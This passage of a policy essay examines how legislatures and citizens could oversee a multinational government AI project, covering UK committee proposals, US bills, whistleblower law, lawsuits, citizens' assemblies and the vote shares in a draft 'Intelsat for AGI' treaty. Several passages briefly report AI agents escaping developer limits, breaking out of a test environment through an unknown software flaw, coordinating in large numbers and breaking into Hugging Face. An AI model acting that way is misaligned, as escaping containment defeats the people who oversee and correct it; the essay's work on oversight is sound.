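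Anthropic's surveillance ban would also be a poor fit for an alliance, because it protected only Americans, and each member's citizens are foreigners to the other members. A ban that protected every member's residents from every member's agencies would restrict the Pentagon more than the one Anthropic asked for.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European laboratory that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract, because it would have no regulator to appeal to. The European Convention on Human Rights limits what Britain and the Netherlands may do with a model, but it does not bind the United States.

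An American contractor on the project would still be subject to American law. Suppose the board outvoted its American member and decided to retrain the model to refuse to select human targets. If American troops already depended on the model, Trump's June order might require the company to get the US government's approval before making the change. The Pentagon could also threaten to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would frighten any contractor with other American business. The Dutch and British ministers could therefore have to wait for the new model even after winning the vote.

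The members could reduce this risk by owning the model's weights and training records, so that another company could take over, as General Electric did at Hanford. They could list the forbidden uses in the founding treaty, where parliaments could read and reject them. They could also give every member's auditors the same access to the contractor. Before paying, the other members would need the United States to promise not to use its power over the company to overturn a vote it had lost.

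## Attempts by legislatures and citizens to gain a say over AI in 2026

No parliament has yet had an allied AI project to vote on, but legislators and campaigners spent much of 2026 seeking more control over frontier AI in general. In the summer, several AI agents escaped the limits their developers had set. By November, British MPs had proposed new powers over developers, members of Congress were pushing bills, and a group of nonprofits had gone to court. Almost all of these efforts were aimed at private companies. In an allied AI project, governments would own the model and classify much of the work, so a measure that works well against OpenAI might not apply to the project.

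### What the Commons business committee proposed

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority, made the most detailed British proposals. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

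Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and makes recommendations on each. The report's main criticism is that AISI depends on companies' goodwill. Companies don't have to show it a model before release, tell it about incidents, or act when its assessment of the risks differs from their own. In September, for example, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it.

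Some of the gaps concern companies' customers more than Parliament, such as who pays for harm. Five bear directly on oversight:

| Gap the committee wants to close | What a law could let Britain see or stop | What would happen with an allied AI project |
|---|---|---|
| No legal right of access to models | AISI could test a model without the developer's permission | AISI might get access as a member's agency, but MPs could still need allies' consent to read its results |
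| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Rules would apply before a developer releases anything | These rules would matter most, because the project might never release its best model |
| No compulsory incident reports | Officials would learn of escapes and other failures | The government would be reporting to itself unless the law also named a parliamentary committee |
| No power to stop | Ministers or a regulator could restrict or halt deployment | Britain could stop its own use of the model, but not a training run in the United States |
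| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff could report dangers with less fear for their jobs | Official secrets law would still apply |

The committee wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable and to be "accountable to Parliament" for those decisions. Ministers would have the power to halt models, and MPs could question them about how they used it. This is sensible for overseeing private companies, since 650 MPs can't license models themselves. It works less well for an allied AI project, because the minister who could halt the model would belong to a government that had paid for it and promised it to allies.

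A law on "developers" might not apply to the government. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by clear implication. In 2017 the Supreme Court applied this rule when it held that the workplace smoking ban did not bind state prisons. Ministers are taking a similar approach to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. After a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government promised only to review whether the new rules should cover its own services.

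The other difficulty, which the committee acknowledges, is that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. An allied AI project with American computers and an American contractor would also be largely outside it, but Britain would have a seat on the project's board. MPs would therefore have more say through a law directing how the British board member votes than through one regulating developers.

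### What ministers have offered Parliament

The government has until January 2027 to reply formally to the committee, because departments normally get two months. But its thinking is fairly clear from what ministers told MPs during the autumn.

On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked what incidents companies had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also objected to the head of a public research agency taking a senior lobbying job at Anthropic. Three days later the AI minister responded with a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), which MPs can read but cannot question when it is made. He described agents that had used an unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment, and others that had coordinated in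 their hundreds over several days. He listed £115 million for two programmes, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents with agents. He proposed no vote and no new power over developers, and did not say whether voluntary commitments were enough.

One of the incidents happened at AISI itself, which stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. This is encouraging evidence that a government will admit its own mistakes with AI. But AISI was running tests designed to find such problems, and no ally seems to have had any claim over the findings. A government that had lost control of a secret model it shared with Washington would have more to hide and might need permission to reveal it.

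Other parliamentarians wanted more than a statement. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). A ban would have the clearest effect on an allied AI project of all the British proposals, provided that it covered the government too. However,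 a backbencher's bill has little chance of passing if the government opposes it.

When asked about regulation later in September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Byrne got a fuller answer on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees. According to the transcript that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published, the prime minister read out a letter from AISI. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027:

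- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Byrne replied that these principles echoed his committee's report. They do, but the committee wanted statutory powers, while Burnham offered principles. Burnham indicated that international agreement should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

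MPs heard about the plan early and could question it, a better position than the Australian parliament had with AUKUS. But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives Parliament no further role. It quotes Burnham as saying that "elected governments" must shape AI's future. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject, but MPs will not normally see its papers. If the compact is non-binding, Parliament will have no right to object to it. The business committee has started gathering evidence on a global convention instead. A convention would presumably be a treaty, so ministers would have to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days.

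Burnham's principles also assume that the developer and the government are different bodies. If several governments owned the model, the condition "governments are told about the risks" would be met from the first day, and AISI would be checking its own employer's project. The principles would need a version for public projects that specifies who outside those governments gets the reports.

The Prime Minister's Office also mentions £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. The Commons does have to approve this spending, but it last refused a department's request for money in 1919, when it rejected funding for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor, so the check is weak in practice.

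### Two bills and a possible committee in Congress

American legislators have more power because they can write and amend bills without the executive branch's permission, but they have not yet passed a law that would let them oversee frontier AI.

In the House, the main bill was the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill since.

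Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and forbid developers to deploy the most advanced models without taking part. A company that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and develop options for managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. This bill does not seem to have passed the Senate either. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

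The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might partly cover an allied AI project. The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has people and buildings cleared for secret work, and the bill provides for classified testing. But the ban applies to models deployed in interstate or foreign commerce, which might not include a model that the project kept for its members' armed forces. The results would also go to the executive branch first, and allied legislators would have no right to them.

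Congress would probably have a better chance of gaining a say over such a project through the defence bill, which passes every year. The members who write it already deal with classified programmes, and in 2023 Congress used it to set conditions on the AUKUS submarines.

In November, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, put forward a more ambitious idea. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that AI systems that do AI research pose a danger urgent enough to justify a special committee of both chambers. The two chambers could create the committee, which remains a proposal, by a resolution that needs no presidential signature, and could give it the power to compel witnesses and documents.

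Such a committee could oversee a secret project more easily than any of the other American measures could. Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to receive classified information, though their staff do, and the executive decides much of what members see. A single committee would also end the current split, in which foreign affairs members question the Commerce Department while intelligence members hear about the NSA.

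A select committee on AI would be much weaker than the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was permanent and handled its own legislation. Select committees are usually temporary and can normally only make recommendations. Congress created a joint select committee on the deficit in 2011 and two more in 2018, on pensions and on its own budget process, and all three ended without agreeing on a bill. Concern about AI crosses party lines, which might make agreement easier, though bipartisan concern about the deficit did not lead the 2011 committee to agree.

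### Whistleblowers inside a secret project

Parliaments have learned much about AI companies from people who left them. The October hearing in London depended on former employees willing to talk, and the business committee wants the law to protect such people better. In Washington, a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, will lapse in January 2027 along with the other bills. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already protects safety staff at the largest developers when they warn the state's attorney general or federal authorities of a catastrophic risk.

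None of this would help much once the work became secret. Britain's whistleblowing law does not protect someone who commits a crime by speaking out, and it excludes employees of the intelligence agencies. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers government contractors as well as officials, and applies to confidential information from another state or an international organisation. It allows no public interest defence. A former engineer on an allied AI project could go to prison for giving MPs the same evidence they heard in October.

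American law lets an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who, if it seems credible, passes it on to be sent to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019, however, the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible and urgent. The committees received it only after its existence had become public.

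The alliance would add a further problem because its staff would come from several countries. A Dutch engineer working at an American site could not count on the American procedure, and originator control might stop her from taking American secrets to an overseer in The Hague. European law would not solve this, because the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive leaves the protection of classified information to national rules. The founders could address the problem fairly easily by appointing one inspector whom any employee may approach and who must inform every member's cleared committee.

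### Letters and lawsuits

People outside government can ask for documents or sue. In September, a left-right coalition wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework for testing models. It warned that poor accountability "would likely lead to a loss of public trust", Semafor reported. The White House had still not published the framework by 6 October. By then, two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

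*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies over how little they had revealed about the tests. A court could plausibly order the agencies to release the unclassified framework, but freedom of information law exempts the classified benchmarks. An allied AI project could classify far more of its rules, and its members would decide which ones.

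In the most ambitious lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The case is at an early stage. Judges may well hesitate to halt an industry under a consumer law, but even a partial success could force the companies to hand over internal documents.

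The same claim would be very unlikely to work against an allied AI project. California's law does not generally apply to public bodies, and the federal government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. The nonprofits could still sue the contractor, but the precedent is discouraging. Binyam Mohamed, whose British case led the Court of Appeal to order the publication of seven paragraphs about his treatment in American custody, also sued a Boeing subsidiary in California for helping to arrange the flights that took him to his interrogators. In September 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss the case before the company had to answer the claim, because hearing it would have risked exposing state secrets.

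### Asking citizens directly

Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people more time with a question than an election does. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, debate and make recommendations. During its presidency of the EU Council in 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends on AI. In a looser exercise in 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result.

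No government seems to have asked a citizens' assembly about a secret project with allies. Members would need security clearance to examine the project. Vetting takes months and would exclude some of those chosen, so the group would no longer be representative of the country. But members could decide without classified information what a shared model should refuse to do, or which findings a government may hide and for how long. An assembly could therefore provide second-order publicity before the project began, and could suitably consider Forethought's proposed limits on the model spec.

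A citizens' assembly's influence would depend on what politicians had promised to do with its recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens helped bring about the 2018 referendum that ended the country's ban on abortion, after a parliamentary committee had taken up its recommendations. In France, Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them.

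Polls reach more people but require less effort from them. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for a report published in March 2025, and 88% said it was important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. Few people would disagree when the question mentions serious harm but no drawbacks to stopping the product.

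That spring, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI faster with fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules. In the autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent wanted developers either to prove superhuman AI safe and controllable before building it or never to build it.

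These surveys suggest that most people want someone other than the companies to have a veto, but they are much less clear about who that should be. "Government or regulators" could mean a minister, an inspector or a parliament, and none of the three questions mentioned secrecy or allies. In 1945 Gallup could ask Americans about the atomic bomb only after the government had used it. Pollsters could ask now whether a legislature should vote before its government joins a classified AI project, and whether people would accept a vote by a committee with security clearance instead.

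## The Intelsat model for an AI project and the votes it would need

The founding text of an allied AI project would largely determine whether legislatures could vote on it. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill drafted such a text for an imagined organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", as an appendix to a Forethought research note. The original Intelsat built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 with a small group of American allies, and at that point the United States held a majority of the votes and a private American company ran the work.

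### How Congress voted on Intelsat

The US Congress passed the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* two years before there was an international agreement for it to read. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in communications satellites. The Act authorised a private, profit-making company, soon called Comsat, to build a global system with other countries.

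Ten Democratic senators objected to giving a company so much control over public policy and filibustered the bill. Albert Gore of Tennessee proposed that the State Department, rather than Comsat, should conduct or supervise all foreign agreements. The Senate rejected this by 56 votes to 19, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > Senate > Vote 315*. The next day, 14 August, it cut off the debate by 63 votes to 27, according to the US Senate's *Cloture Motions*. It had last done so in 1927, according to the US Senate's *Turning Point*. The House cleared the bill on 27 August by 372 votes to 10.

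Gore lost, but the Act let the President supervise Comsat's relations with foreign governments. The President also appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent. Comsat had to tell the State Department about its foreign business negotiations. Comsat, the President and the communications regulator each had to report to Congress every year, and Congress kept the right to amend or repeal the Act.

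Neither chamber voted on the international agreement that followed. The executive branch signed it on 20 August 1964 without asking for the Senate's approval, and it took effect the same day. The text, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), let each government join by signature alone or sign subject to approval at home. Ten governments, including Denmark, later gave notice of approval. Folketingstidende's *Agreement Establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* shows that the agreement went before the Danish parliament.

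A government still waiting for approval could send an observer, who could speak but not vote. If the government neither obtained approval nor applied the agreement provisionally within nine months, its signature lapsed. A parliament could therefore keep its country out, but it could not change the text, and work was already under way because Comsat had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed.

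### A manager with 61% of the votes

A committee of members governed Intelsat, and each member had votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The negotiators based the shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. The United States got 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and Germany 6.1% each. Comsat held the American share and also managed the system, so the manager cast most of the votes on the committee that supervised it.

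The allies' main protection was a voting rule for fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite. These needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European support. For a few urgent matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days of deadlock, so the United States could proceed with just those three allies. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

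Comsat also had to give any representative on the committee the information he needed to do his job, and it needed the committee's approval for any contract worth more than $500,000. Small members had less access to this information because countries with less than 1.5%, such as the Netherlands with 1%, had to share a representative.

It was less clear whom voters could hold responsible. Britain's share belonged to the Postmaster General, a minister whom MPs could question, but Comsat's directors answered mostly to telephone companies and private shareholders. The Soviet lawyer I. Cheprov accused American monopolies of disguising their schemes as international cooperation. Doyle replied in *International Satellite Communications and the Law* that 130,000 members of the public elected six of the directors and about 160 communications businesses elected another six. This was a fair answer to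 the charge of monopoly, but voters in Rome or Ottawa could not remove any of these directors.

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink by then. Talks began in February 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, ended Comsat's management role after a transition that ran until 1979, and gave every member state one vote in a new assembly.

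MacAskill's draft treaty is also temporary. It requires permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But the 2025 Forethought report warns that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its lead grows. Intelsat's other members could expect to catch up with American satellites, but a country that controlled the first AGI might use it to extend its lead, and would then have little reason to renegotiate.

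### What the founders' shares add up to

The draft lists nine founders: the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to the chip industry (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or tried to train very large models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no votes.

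Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and none could pass without the United States because everyone else together has at most 48%. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need agreement from two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four founders could block one, however few shares they held.

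If every shareholder voted, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67% of the vote, just above the 66.7% that the two-thirds rule requires. If they lost a founder with even half a percent, they would need votes from other shareholders.

But many shares would carry no votes. Companies' shares carry none, and the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries, so the shares set aside for non-members presumably carry none either. Each non-voting share increases the American proportion of the voting shares.

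| Who can vote | Equity with votes | American proportion of votes | Extra equity the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shareholder | 100% | 52% | 14.7% |
| Founders, and other countries that buy the whole 23% | 90% | 57.8% | 8% |
| Founders, and other countries that buy half of the 23% | 78.5% | 66.2% | 0.3% |
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% | None |

The United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself once 22% of the equity has no vote. If the 10% for countries in good standing does not vote, this happens when companies buy slightly more than half of the shares on sale. The United States would also have two-thirds on the project's first day if unsold shares don't vote. The founders would probably choose the contractor and set the first limits on the model spec around then.

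The founders' test would still protect the allies, but it appears only in the summary. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, and does not mention a count of founders. If governments signed the draft as it stands, the United States might be able to decide everything alone, including changes to the rules that other parliaments had approved.

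This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong and wants "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions. But parliaments would be approving a treaty whose wording would bind them. Intelsat's negotiators solved this more neatly by defining the threshold as the largest member's votes plus a fixed amount. Such a rule would require allied support no matter how many shares lost their votes.

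The draft does not say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2% and the Netherlands about 1%. In MacAskill's summary, only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors. New Zealand, and possibly the Netherlands, would therefore have no seat unless they could share one, as Intelsat's small members did.

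The list of major decisions leaves out some important ones. It does not mention pausing or continuing a training run, so the United States could decide this alone. It seems the United States could also act alone to change the limit (10²⁷ calculations in the draft) above which members need the project's permission to train a model. However, a separate clause requires a supermajority for a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions that developers must meet before they build more capable models. The allies could use that policy to fix in advance when the project must pause.

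MacAskill's summary also proposes physical checks, which might protect a small ally better than its votes would. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. The draft treaty contains neither idea, though it places half the computing power outside the United States. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the Americans might not accept the kill switches, and suggests letting each founder destroy only its own chips. In either version the switch belongs to a government, so a prime minister could stop the project, or decide not to, without consulting parliament.

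MacAskill defends the American majority by arguing that the United States would not join on weaker terms, and that the most likely alternative is a project it dominates completely. This is plausible, and under the founders' test each ally would hold a quarter of a veto, which is more influence than a customer has. He has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote about it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI behave as intended.

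### Nine constitutions and one treaty

The draft gives legislatures no role. It creates no parliamentary body, and it does not say how members ratify it, when it takes effect or how a country can leave. The 1964 Intelsat agreement covered those last three points, and let a member withdraw on three months' notice if it paid what it owed. Domestic constitutions would partly make up for the omissions, because each founder has its own rules on who must approve a treaty.

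| Founder | Who must approve a binding treaty | Majority | Could the government avoid a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Senate, or both chambers if the president asks for an ordinary law | Two-thirds of senators present, or a simple majority in each chamber | Perhaps on the agreement itself, but not on new money |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, though the Commons can object | Simple majority to object | Yes |
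| Canada | Nobody, though ministers normally show the treaty to the Commons for 21 sitting days | None | Yes |
| Australia | Nobody, though a committee makes a recommendation | None | Yes |
| New Zealand | Nobody, though a committee normally has 15 sitting days to examine it | None | Yes |
| Germany | The Bundestag by law, with the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) taking part | Simple majority | Only if existing law already covers everything in the agreement |
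| Netherlands | Both chambers of parliament | Simple majority, or two-thirds if the treaty conflicts with the constitution | Yes, if nobody asks for a vote within 30 days |
| Japan | Both chambers of the Diet, though the lower one prevails if they disagree | Simple majority | Only if existing laws and budgets already cover it |
| South Korea | The National Assembly | Simple majority, with more than half of the members present | Hardly, because the constitution names treaties on important international organisations |

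The four founders that need no vote are all members of Five Eyes. MacAskill chose the Five Eyes countries because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, so most of the governments best prepared to keep the project's secrets could join without a vote. Canada's rule is only a policy, which the government adopted in 2008 and can set aside. In New Zealand the committee's report goes to the House, but the government may ratify regardless of what the report recommends.

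In the Netherlands, a treaty counts as approved unless parliament asks for a debate and vote within 30 days. A fifth of the members of either chamber can demand one, which means 30 people in the House, and a treaty on frontier AI would surely attract that many. More worryingly, Dutch ministers may skip parliamentary approval altogether in exceptional cases where the kingdom's interests require a treaty to stay secret. Japan's constitution lets the Diet approve a treaty after the cabinet has concluded it, if circumstances make this necessary. A government that believed AGI was months away could make a case for using either provision.

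An American president would probably not seek the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The Intelsat method is easier. Congress passes a law that sets out the project's purpose, and the executive then signs an agreement to carry it out. Congress also used an ordinary law to approve American membership of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1945. Opponents in the Senate could still insist on 60 votes to end the debate. The Intelsat method gives Congress a real vote, but members cast it when they know only what the project is for, before they know what the government will promise to allies.

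All nine governments could also try a non-binding text. In November 2025 South Korea signed a memorandum with the United States, promising to invest $350 billion there. The opposition wanted the National Assembly to ratify it, but the government replied that it needed no ratification because it had no legal force. Japan had signed a similar memorandum for $550 billion that September. If governments can put sums like these into a memorandum, they could do the same with the first stage of an allied AI project.

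Funding is one of two parts of MacAskill's plan that would be hard to carry out that way. He mentions that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, the eight smaller founders would owe at least $150 billion for their combined 15% share. Most of their parliaments would have to vote on this spending in some form, though ministers could spread it over several years and several budget lines.

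The other is the ban on training very large models outside the project. A promise between governments does not bind private companies, so most founding countries would need a new law. This matters most in the United States, which has the companies with the most to lose. A president might try to stretch existing powers, as the Commerce Department did with its export letter to Anthropic in June, but companies facing the end of their main business would have strong reason to sue. A legislature that wanted conditions in the treaty would have its best chance to demand them when voting on this law, since the plan depends on the project having no competitors.

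### Instructions for the person who votes

The project's board might vote every month for twenty years after a parliament ratifies the treaty. Legislatures that want to control those votes have two models already in use, besides the German law on rescue loans.

Since Denmark joined the European Union's predecessor in 1973, a committee of its parliament has told ministers how far they may go in European negotiations. Before an important meeting in Brussels, the minister explains the government's position to the 17-member European Affairs Committee. Each party's representatives count for all the seats the party holds in parliament, and the minister may proceed unless parties with a majority of seats object. If the negotiations move outside the agreed position, the minister has to come back for a new mandate.

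The Danish mandate binds ministers politically rather than legally. It works because Denmark has usually had minority governments, which the other parties can remove, and because the minister speaks to the committee before the meeting, while the position can still change. The committee can hear the minister's fallback position in private, so other governments don't learn how much Denmark would concede.

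Congress controls American votes at the World Bank and the IMF. The 1945 act forbids the president to accept a change to the American share of the IMF, or an amendment to its founding articles, unless Congress allows it by law. Later laws govern how American representatives vote on particular subjects. Since 1977 they have generally had to oppose loans to governments that seriously violate human rights, unless the money meets people's basic needs. Since 1989 they may vote for a development project with significant environmental effects only if an assessment of those effects has been available for at least 120 days.

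Congress used the same technique at Intelsat. A 1985 law (United States Code, 2004) required the Secretary of State to instruct the American member to ensure that Intelsat documented the costs behind certain prices. The law also committed the United States to supporting a particular amendment to the Intelsat agreement. Congress later protected Comsat from being sued for carrying out the government's "specific, written instruction". This gave the company a reason to get its orders in writing, which also makes them much easier for a committee to request afterwards.

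The effect of these laws depends on the American share of the vote. The United States has about 16% of the votes at the World Bank, so the loans it opposes often go ahead. But when a decision needs 85% of the votes, Congress can block it even if every other member supports it. Governments agreed in 2010 to double the IMF's permanent resources and give more votes to countries such as China and India. The change could not take effect until Congress approved it in December 2015.

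Presidents don't always accept such instructions. In 2009 Barack Obama signed a law containing several of them and said he would not let them limit his power to conduct foreign relations. The House responded by voting 429 to 2 to cut off the money if he ignored the instructions.

If the United States held 52% of the votes in an allied AI project, an instruction from Congress would settle every ordinary decision for all the members and could block any major one. The Dutch House of Representatives could give its minister an equally strict mandate and still lose almost every vote. Its mandate would matter mainly for major decisions, and only if the treaty included the founders' test, because a Dutch refusal would then be one of the four needed to block.

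### A Danish mandate for a secret vote

Suppose the Netherlands adopted the Danish system, and the board was due to vote in two weeks on letting the members' armed forces use a new model. The test results are secret, and American officials produced most of them. The decision might go like this:

1. The minister sends a classified paper to a cleared committee of the Dutch House. It describes the proposal, the test results, any disagreement among the testers and how the minister wants to vote.
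2. The committee questions the minister and the testers in private.
3. Each party's representative speaks for all of that party's seats. If parties with a majority of seats object, the Dutch official must vote against.
4. If they don't object, the official may vote for the proposal on the conditions the committee has heard. If the board changes the terms, the minister goes back to the committee.
5. After the meeting, the minister tells the whole House how the Netherlands voted and gives as much of the reason as secrecy allows.

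The first step requires American consent, because the test results are under originator control. Asking for consent each time would not be enough, since the United States could refuse the day before the vote. The founding treaty would have to let each member's cleared committee see anything the board receives for a decision.

The third step is harder to adapt. A Danish representative who speaks for a party can discuss the matter with colleagues first, but in a cleared committee, a few people would commit the votes of members who may not know what the question was. The Dutch House already has a partial answer, because its committee on the intelligence services consists of party leaders, who often decide for their colleagues anyway. But they are among the busiest people in parliament and may not have time to read a long technical report on how a model behaves.

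Secret committees also leak. In 2014, someone on or near that Dutch committee told a newspaper what the committee had heard about the collection of telephone data, and neither prosecutors nor a House inquiry identified the source. The other founders would take this into account when deciding what to send to The Hague.

A parliament also has to decide whether its silence counts as consent. Under the Danish rule, the minister may go ahead unless parties with a majority object. This is reasonable when a committee meets nearly every week and handles hundreds of proposals. For an irreversible decision, such as releasing a model's weights, a parliament would be safer with the German rule, under which the representative must vote no unless the legislature has said yes.

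The most serious objection is that two weeks would be far too long if a member were under attack and its forces needed the model that night. But the committee could approve a position on emergencies in advance, with limits on what the armed forces may do and a duty to report within days. A minister who exceeded those limits would at least have broken a rule the committee had agreed to.

The American technique would suit some of these decisions better. Congress could bar the American representative by law from voting to release a model's weights until the cleared committees have had the safety assessment for 60 days. The law would be public even though the assessment was secret, so voters would know what had to happen before a release. The requirement would not depend on a committee's mood or on ministers' fear of losing office. Because nothing major can pass without the United States, the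 law would in effect apply to all nine founders. But legislators would have to foresee the decision, and a fixed waiting period copied from development loans could be far too long or too short for AI.

### A joint committee of legislators

Under national mandates, each parliament deals only with its own minister. If a vote leads to a bad outcome, each minister can tell their own parliament's committee that the other members insisted on it, and no committee can check. Legislators from all the member countries could compare these accounts if they met.

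The European Union has tried this with Europol, its police agency, through the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, which first met in 2017. Each national parliament may send up to four members and the European Parliament up to sixteen, so a full meeting has more than a hundred people. The group normally meets twice a year. Europol's director and the chair of its management board must appear when the group asks, and the EU's data protection supervisor appears at least once a year. The group can request documents, and Europol must consult it on long-term plans. Since 2022, two of the group's members have been able to attend some management board meetings, without a vote.

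The group can't block a decision, change the budget or dismiss the director, and separate rules govern access to classified information. It is also large and meets only twice a year, which makes sustained questioning difficult. Still, members of small parliaments can question the agency directly instead of relying on their own minister's account. They also hear the concerns of colleagues in other countries, which can prompt questions at home.

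An allied AI project could have a smaller and stronger body of this kind, with four legislators from each of nine founders. Its 36 members would be few enough to get security clearances and meet every month. The treaty could treat them as part of the project, so that originator control did not stop the board from showing them its papers. It could also let the delegations of any four founders delay a major decision for 30 days. Four founders can block such a decision under MacAskill's second test, and the delay would give their legislators time to persuade their governments to do so.

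The committee's members would be elected, but no voter would choose the committee as a whole, and New Zealand's four members would represent far fewer people than America's four. Each delegation would need members from opposition parties, or the committee would mostly repeat what the governments had already agreed. Security officials would object to 36 more people in nine countries reading test results, and they would have a point, because knowledge of the model's weaknesses would be very valuable to an enemy. The treaty could partly meet that objection by letting members read papers only on secure premises and by withholding technical details such as the weights.

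Congress might be the hardest legislature to persuade to take part. Its committees can already summon the American official who would cast 52% of the votes, so they might see little to gain from questioning that official jointly with foreign legislators. The other eight parliaments would want Congress to take part because only its members could ask the official to explain a vote.

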